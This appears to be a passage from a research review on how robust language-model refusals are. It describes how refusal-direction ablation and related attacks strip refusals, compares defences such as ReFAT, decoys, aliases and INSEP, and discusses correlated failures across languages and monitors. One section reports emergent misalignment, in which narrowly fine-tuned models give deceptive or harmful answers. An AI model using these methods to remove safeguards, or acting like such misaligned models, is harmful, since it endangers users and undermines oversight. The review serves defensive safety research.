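*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) did include that control. Its method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the hidden states during some of the training on harmful requests, so the model must learn to refuse without it. Because training changes the hidden states, ReFAT recomputes the direction every few steps. The table shows harmful-compliance rates under ablation.

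| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

MMLU scores fell by 0.7 points in Llama and Mistral and rose slightly in Gemma. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the share Mistral answered fell from 92.4 to 88.4 percent, the same as after ordinary refusal training. Llama and Gemma hardly changed.

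Some answers from the ablated Llama suggest that a second signal had taken over. The model began in a chatty, agreeable tone, then declined to explain how to steal someone's identity. Ablation had apparently removed what normally produces the stock opening, but the model still refused.

Later tests of ReFAT were less favourable. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) recomputed the refusal direction on a ReFAT-trained Llama 3 8B and ablated it. The harmful-compliance rate was only 4.4 percent, compared with 85.1 percent for the undefended model, but the ablated model's score for conversational quality had dropped to 2.46 out of 10, so some of the apparent safety was just bad output. When they repeated the procedure for up to eight rounds, each time computing a new direction with the earlier ones removed, harmful compliance reached 60 percent. Even without ablation,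 the ReFAT-trained model answered only 60.4 percent of XSTest prompts, compared with 94.8 percent for the original model.

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that ReFAT gave Qwen2.5 7B almost no protection. With a recomputed direction, the average harm score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.73 after ReFAT and 0.80 without it. Muhamed and colleagues had more success with the newer Qwen3 8B, where ReFAT reduced compliance under ablation from 90.7 to 8.4 percent with little over-refusal. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the model and on how researchers carry out the training.

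Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, used a related method called DeepRefusal. They computed one direction from the original model, kept it fixed throughout training, and at each step removed it from randomly chosen layers and tokens. They also trained the model to switch to a refusal after the first 20 or so tokens of a harmful answer.

After training, ablating a direction recomputed on the trained model produced harmful answers to 0.2 percent of requests in Llama 3 8B, down from 92.5 percent before training, and to none in Gemma 7B, down from 78.9 percent. In Llama 2 7B, it still produced harmful answers to 36.9 percent of requests. Ablating the original model's direction produced none in the trained Llama 2, so a defender who tested only that direction would have thought the model was fully protected.

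The training lowered scores only slightly on most tests of ability. Llama 3 lost 0.2 points on MMLU and 3 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, but its score for conversational quality fell from 6.9 to 5.9. The four trained models, which also included Mistral 7B, refused between 8.5 and 30.5 percent of 200 harmless prompts.

When Xie and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does, compliance under ablation was 75.8 percent. They found the recomputed directions unstable. But this variant also failed when they started its answer with harmful text. The rest of the training should have prevented that failure, so the choice of direction may not have been the only problem.

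They also varied the chance of removing the direction during training. That chance applied to each layer and again to each token within it, so a value of 0.5 meant removal at roughly a quarter of the positions. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Chance of removal in training | Compliance, original direction ablated | Compliance, recomputed direction ablated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
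| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At 0.3, ablating the original direction had little effect on refusals, but ablating a recomputed direction still ended most of them. The signal may have moved, or the model may have gained a second copy and ablating the new difference in means removed both. From 0.5 upwards, refusals persisted after either direction was ablated, but the model also refused increasing numbers of harmless requests. A model that refuses half of all harmless requests is likely to refuse a harmful one after almost any disturbance.

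### Hiding the route

Another defence hides the refusal signal from attackers without adding a route. Muhamed and colleagues changed a few MLP neurons to write a large decoy signal at right angles to the refusal signal whenever it appears. An attacker who computes a difference in means then finds mostly the decoy. After ablation, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 1.8 percent of requests, compared with 85.1 percent without the defence. The defence lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.3 points and the share of XSTest prompts it answered from 94.8 to 91.6 percent.

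The decoy's strength relative to the real refusal signal has to vary from prompt to prompt. If the decoy were always ten times as strong, a single ablation would remove both. The neurons therefore respond roughly to the square of the refusal signal, which makes the ratio vary. The researchers also tried simpler linear disguises, but when they recomputed the direction, the disguises failed, with compliance rates of 68 to 92 percent.

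Repeated recomputation also weakened the decoy defence. With several decoys, compliance reached 65 percent within eight rounds, close to the 60 percent for ReFAT. By design, decoys add no second route to refusal, yet they resisted about as well as ReFAT, which might have added one. A slow rise in compliance over several rounds is therefore not evidence of a second route.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) disguises the refusal signal. The method edits the matrices that write refusal signals to the residual stream so that they write small random vectors, or aliases, instead, and edits later matrices to read the aliases as if they were the original signals. With the refusal direction recomputed after the edit, Gemma 2 9B's refusal score under ablation rose from −16.0 to −1.3. This is a large gain, but the score without ablation was 7.2, so the attack still had a considerable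 effect. The share of GSM8K problems solved fell from 0.56 to 0.34, and MMLU fell by about 5 points. Llama 3 8B lost much less ability, and its refusal score under ablation rose from 5.7 to 7.8.

When Brugere and colleagues applied aliases to Qwen2.5 7B, the harm score under ablation was only 0.04, but about 46 percent of answers were incoherent and over-refusal rose from 5 to 33 percent. The results also varied widely between repetitions.

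Brugere and colleagues propose INSEP, a method that trains a model to make its hidden states for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference in means. Additional training terms preserve the model's original refusals and helpful answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP reduced the harm score under recomputed ablation from 0.80 to 0.05. The MMLU score did not fall, and over-refusal rose from 5 to 6 percent. INSEP also had the best average result on a measure combining safety, answer quality and MMLU across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

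The prompts used to compute the attack directions largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts, though, and Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a direction against the trained model. INSEP makes refusal depend on something that is hard to find with a difference in means, but that could still be a single signal.

Secrecy matters for the decoy and alias methods. Truong recommends applying aliases before a model's first release, since anyone who has the original can attack that instead. Muhamed and colleagues likewise assume that attackers never see the model without its decoys. A real backup, by contrast, should protect refusals even if the attacker knows exactly where the original signal was.

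### Keeping refusal through further training

Users often fine-tune chat models for their own tasks, which can damage refusal even without ablation. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on just ten harmful examples. Before training, they found a cone of refusal directions like the one Wollschläger and colleagues described. During training, harmful requests activated these directions progressively less, and the model complied more often. The cone had also shifted when the researchers re-estimated it. Having several refusal directions did not prevent the loss of refusal, because the same few examples changed the whole set.

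Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's method for preventing this leaves the original weights unchanged and learns small edits to the hidden states. Each edit has a part inside the space spanned by the refusal directions and a part at right angles to it. The method penalises the squared length of the first part, so the model can learn its new task mainly through the second. They report that models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families stayed about as safe as before fine-tuning and still performed competitively on the new tasks.

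This preserves the model's existing refusal without adding a new route to it. It protects only the directions that the search found, so edits at right angles to those directions can still weaken refusal through later layers.

### Telling a backup from a moved signal

Recomputing the refusal direction after training is necessary but can still give the wrong answer. A disguised single signal may pass for redundancy, and the test may miss a real backup that varies together with the original.

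A better test would separate the two. Researchers could ablate the original direction throughout the trained model and search the ablated model for a new direction that controls refusal and is at right angles to the original. They could then ablate the original direction alone, the new one alone, and both together.

| What training did | Ablate original only | Ablate new only | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
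| Hid the original signal from the usual search | refusal lost | little change | refusal lost |
| Moved the signal | little change | refusal lost | refusal lost |
| Added a backup | little change | little change | refusal lost |
| Moved refusal somewhere the search can't find | little change | little change | little change |

The third row requires a continuous measure of refusal, to rule out a single sum that exceeds the refusal threshold by a large margin. A backup should restore most of the original strength or already supply it. Researchers should also check that the answers remain coherent, compare models with similar over-refusal, and repeat the test with random directions that disturb the model equally. Adding the new direction alone to a harmless request should cause a refusal while the original direction stays ablated. If it doesn't, the new direction may only help the old one.

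The Llama 3 model that Xie and colleagues trained with a removal chance of 0.5 is a good candidate for this test. It kept refusing when they ablated either the original direction or a recomputed one. They did not ablate both at once, so the results fit both the third and fourth rows.

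## Whether the parts fail together

A model could pass this test and still be poorly protected. Researchers usually ablate one part at a time, on requests that the model would otherwise refuse, but a disguised request, an unfamiliar language or careless training may disable several parts at once. Extra routes to a refusal therefore help only to the extent that they fail on different requests.

### Three routes on paper

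Suppose a model has three routes to a refusal, any one of which is enough, and each misses 10 percent of harmful requests. The model fails to refuse only when all three miss the same request. If the misses are independent, this happens for 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of harmful requests.

Now suppose that something disables all three routes on 5 percent of requests, while each still misses 10 percent overall. On the other 95 percent of requests, each route misses a fraction q, where

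0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

so q is about 0.053. The share of requests that all three miss is

0.05 + 0.95q³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5.0 percent, which is 50 times the figure for independent routes. The second and third routes have only halved the failure rate of the first. A fourth would lower it from 5.014 to 5.001 percent, whereas halving the shared failures would roughly halve the total.

Extra routes can also cause more over-refusal. If each of three routes wrongly fires on 2 percent of harmless requests, independently of the others, the model refuses 5.9 percent of them (1 − 0.98³). If all three fire on the same harmless requests, the figure stays at 2 percent. The worst case is therefore a set of routes that miss the same harmful requests but fire on different harmless ones.

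A model could instead refuse only when at least two of the three routes fire, which is closer to a sum with a threshold. With independent errors, it would miss 2.8 percent of harmful requests and refuse about 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The shared cause would raise misses to 5.8 percent and account for most of them under this rule too.

Engineers call such events common-cause failures. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes several models of them in a handbook for risk analysts. The simplest uses a number β, the fraction of each part's failures that come from a cause disabling the whole group. If each part fails with probability Q and the system needs only one of three parts, the probability that the system fails is approximately

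((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ

In the example above, Q is 0.10 and β is 0.5, because half of each route's misses come from the shared cause. Other values of β give these results:

| β | Harmful requests that all three routes miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even a β of 1 percent doubles the failure rate. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of around 1 to 10 percent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values when parts share a design, an environment or maintenance. Routes inside one language model share their training data and read the same hidden states, so there is little reason to expect their β to be at the low end of that range.

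Parts that look different can still share a weak point. The NRC handbook mentions a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. Similarly, two harm detectors that respond to different words but act through the same late-layer neuron would both depend on that neuron working.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

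*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as software engineers had hoped. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for deciding whether radar data justified launching an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

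Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at both universities made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used.

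Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a prediction of 115. Most of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different. The agents that made this mistake came from different companies and wrote in different languages.

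Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every trio of programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. However, one bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and the other two programs in a trio can easily outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, since the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

Failures can coincide like this even if no program affects another, because some inputs are harder for everyone. For refusals, suppose that a tenth of harmful requests are disguised, and that each of three routes misses 2 percent of the plain requests and 82 percent of the disguised ones. Each route then misses 10 percent overall. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of request, all three routes miss

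0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percent, slightly more than in the example with the shared cause. An attacker who sent only disguised requests would get 55 percent of them past all three routes.

### Refusing in many languages

Translating a request changes almost every token but not what the user wants. If a model had a separate mechanism for refusing in each language, disabling one would leave the others intact.

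Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found the opposite. They translated English requests into 13 other languages and extracted refusal directions in the usual way. Ablating the English direction ended most refusals in every language in which the models normally refuse. Ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction had the same effect in the three models they tested, raising compliance rates to nearly 90 percent or higher. Refusals in these languages share something that one intervention can disable. Similarly, steering along any of 11 category directions made Gemma refuse requests of every kind.

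Without ablation, though, refusal can fail in one language while working in another. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 29.2 percent in Korean and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to harmful and harmless requests being harder to tell apart in the model's hidden states in some languages. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's hidden states for harmful and harmless requests were further apart in Yoruba than in German, where it complied with only 3.5 percent of harmful requests.

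Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little training data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5 14B in three more languages. The model complied with 25 percent of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Results in Belarusian were much like those in English, and the Belarusian refusal direction worked in other languages too. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reduce refusals even in their own languages, and the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on refusals in English.

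Ivanova concludes that refusal directions are universal only among languages in which the model already refuses fairly often. Her result doesn't show that Bashkir has a separate refusal mechanism. If the model hardly ever refuses in Bashkir, subtracting its activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones may yield a direction that has little to do with refusing. Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik, so the model could often refuse in these languages, but the requests alone usually didn't make it do so.

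In Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, the harm signal may get lost between the middle layers and the response. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that the model's middle-layer harm directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of about 0.90 between English and the others. The researchers then added the harm direction as the model generated each token. This made the model refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered in the Indian languages, but only 4 percent of benign requests. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13 percent of the harmful requests.

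The later layers had less in common across languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. In the middle of the network, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. In the last layer, at most two were shared. The researchers suggest this is why refusal can fail in one language and not in another. But the last layers also determine the next word, and words differ between languages, so the model could be using different experts to express the same decision.

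These results suggest that refusals in different languages can depend on a shared harm signal. If that signal is missing, as it may be for a well-disguised request, refusals should fail in all of them. When the signal is present, weak later steps in one language affect refusals only in that language.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found less sharing across 18 languages and three models. The subspaces that separated harmful from harmless requests were 40 to 65 degrees from the English one even in the languages with the most training data, and almost at right angles to it in those with the least. In some of the languages with the least data, such as Yoruba and Zulu, probes could barely detect harm in the late layers. These results may differ from the Sarvam study's partly because Sarvam's developers built it for Indian languages. The studies also used different methods, which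 could also matter because a probe's weights can differ between two languages even when the differences in means are parallel.

Ifebi and colleagues also searched for several refusal directions at once, as in the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues described. Only the first direction separated harmful from harmless requests across languages. The others worked in English, but in other languages they added little separation or even reduced it. Any redundancy these directions provide may therefore exist only in English. However, the researchers selected the directions for how well they separated prompts and did not check whether each one controls refusals.

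### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Training can also cause the parts to fail together. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri showed that training on ten harmful examples was enough to weaken a whole set of refusal directions. More surprisingly, some models that learn bad behavior in one area then behave badly in others.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. If a model's good conduct depended on a separate mechanism for each subject, bad training in one subject should not affect its conduct in others.

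*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) summarises two follow-up studies that looked for something the damaged models have in common. Soligo and colleagues extracted "misalignment directions" from models trained on different harmful datasets and found them very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Ablating one model's direction in other models also reduced their misconduct. Researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find features for a misaligned persona, and these features can be used to increase or reduce the misconduct.

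The models in the first of these studies were more alike than their training data suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that they were all fine-tuned from one released model, with a method that allows only restricted changes to the weights. Finding similar directions in them therefore doesn't show that other models would develop the same weakness.

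Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they pasted the output of each of 368 heads into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the hidden state along that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, which would almost never happen by chance.

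They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model. The table shows how often the copies gave answers that an AI judge rated both misaligned and coherent.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

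The heads matter, but other parts must also contribute, because misconduct remained in all three copies. Swapping the three shared heads' outputs between copies preserved much of the heads' effect. The main test used only nine prompts. The researchers also computed all three directions from the same set of answers, written by the medical copy, which may have made the rankings more alike.

Li and colleagues found that different kinds of training don't always produce a shared direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial training had a cosine of 0.77, but the directions from medical and insecure-code training had a cosine of −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered its misconduct rate from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 percent. They did not include a random direction in this comparison, so we can't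 tell how much of the rise is specific to the insecure-code direction.

The shared format of the training data seems to be part of the reason. The medical, financial and sports datasets all pair requests for advice with bad answers. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code, the cosine between the directions from the original and rewritten data was only 0.46. The three datasets may therefore be much less than three independent tests of whether damage spreads in the same way, even though their subjects differ.

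Li and colleagues also found that the damage varies between prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the original model's hidden state for each test prompt was from the average for the training prompts. Prompts that were further away produced less misconduct after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern like this. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil persona.

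Emergent misalignment is thus a shared but limited cause of failure, like an event that weakens all three routes but has the most effect on those closest to the training data. These experiments measured the advice that models give, so they don't show whether refusals or moral judgments fail in the same way. Researchers could look for such failures in the heads that Liga and colleagues found behind verdicts of every kind.

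### What sharing is good for

Shared representations also let improvements carry over between languages. Wang and colleagues found that adding the English refusal direction reduced Gemma 2 9B's compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, and from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba. In Sarvam-30B, a shared harm direction let researchers restore many refusals in five languages with the same method. A developer who had to build a separate mechanism for each language would probably do worst in the languages with the least data.

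This evidence comes from steering, and the effects of training may spread differently. Adding a direction at a chosen strength is easier than teaching a model when to refuse, and adding it strongly enough will also make the model refuse harmless requests. The emergent-misalignment studies suggest that training on one subject can affect others, but those studies trained models on examples of bad behavior. The effects of training on good behavior could spread in the same way, and if they do, the spread may also depend on format and on how close new requests are to the training data.

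Sharing can also make monitoring easier. If a model represents harm similarly in every language, one probe can detect it in all of them, and developers need only enough labelled examples to train that probe. But a probe that reads the same signal as the refusal mechanism is a poor backup when that signal is missing. Suppose that refusal and the probe each miss 10 percent of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of these requests get past both. If both miss the same 5 percent because the harm signal is absent, and their other misses are independent, about 5.3 percent get past both.

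A separate monitor does not necessarily fail independently of the model it monitors either. Llama Guard 3 was trained separately from Qwen2, yet in Zhao and colleagues' tests it missed most of the jailbreaks that got past Qwen2. The classifier that read Qwen2's own harm signal did much better. To tell whether the failures were correlated, we would also need each monitor's overall miss rate on harmful requests.

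Sharing helps when the shared part works and something specific to one language or subject is weak, but it hurts when an attacker, a disguise or further training disables the shared part. A developer could get some of the benefits of both sharing and separation by keeping one well-trained harm signal and adding a route that doesn't use it, although the training experiments on backups have not yet shown that the resulting models contain such a route.

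### Measuring joint failure

A direct test would ask how often route B fails on ordinary inputs *given that route A has failed*. Knight and Leveson define two failures as independent if knowing about one doesn't change the probability of the other:

P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails)

Take 1,000 harmful requests and two routes that each miss 100 of them, either independently or with the shared cause from the earlier example.

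| | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes miss | 10 | 53 |
| Only A misses | 90 | 47 |
| Only B misses | 90 | 47 |
| Neither misses | 810 | 853 |
| P(B fails given that A fails) | 10% | 53% |

A thousand requests are enough to tell these cases apart. With 100 failures of A, the 95 percent interval for B's failure rate among them would be roughly 6 to 17 percent in the first case and 43 to 62 percent in the second.

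The usual ablation experiment can rank the two models in the wrong order. Researchers often start with requests that the intact model refuses and count how many it still refuses after they ablate A. The independent model refuses 990 of the 1,000 requests when intact, and B alone refuses 900 of those, or 91 percent. The model with the shared cause refuses 947 when intact, and B alone refuses 900 of those, or 95 percent. The second model looks more robust, but in normal use it answers 53 of the harmful requests, while the independent model answers 10. The experiment misses this difference because it excludes requests that the intact model answers, which are the ones on which both routes fail.

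Researchers could test directly whether A and B fail together by disabling B and recording which requests A still refuses, then disabling A and recording which ones B refuses. Both runs would need to use the same requests, including those that the intact model answers. The experiments on refusal directions by Arditi, Wollschläger, Winninger, Xie and their colleagues instead measure how much refusal remains after an intervention.

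Self-repair complicates the measurement. If B becomes active only when researchers ablate A, it may cause refusals in the experiment that it would not cause in normal use. Researchers can check for this by using requests that don't activate A in the intact model. If the model still refuses one, something other than A must have caused the refusal.

Researchers should also report how often each part still works when the other fails. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the same mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times. The second program was still right in 84 percent of the 231 cases where the first failed, but the first also failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

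The mix of requests matters just as much. In the example with disguised requests, B misses 68 percent of the requests that A misses, even though the two are independent within each kind. Separate figures for plain requests, each type of jailbreak and each language would show whether the routes share a mechanism or just fail more often on the same kinds of requests. Running the test on harmless requests would show whether extra routes also add to over-refusal.

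Comparing a model's responses to the same requests in different languages is a simpler test that needs no ablation. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 25.0 percent of harmful requests in Japanese and 29.2 percent in Korean. If failures in the two languages were independent, about 7.3 percent of requests would succeed in both. A much higher figure would mean that the same requests tend to get through in both languages, so checking each request in several languages before answering would help less.

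Testing whether very reliable routes fail independently is impractical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. If two routes each missed one harmful request in 10,000 and failed independently, both would miss the same request only once in 100 million, and checking that would take several hundred million harmful requests. But refusals in current open models fail often enough for researchers to measure the overlap.
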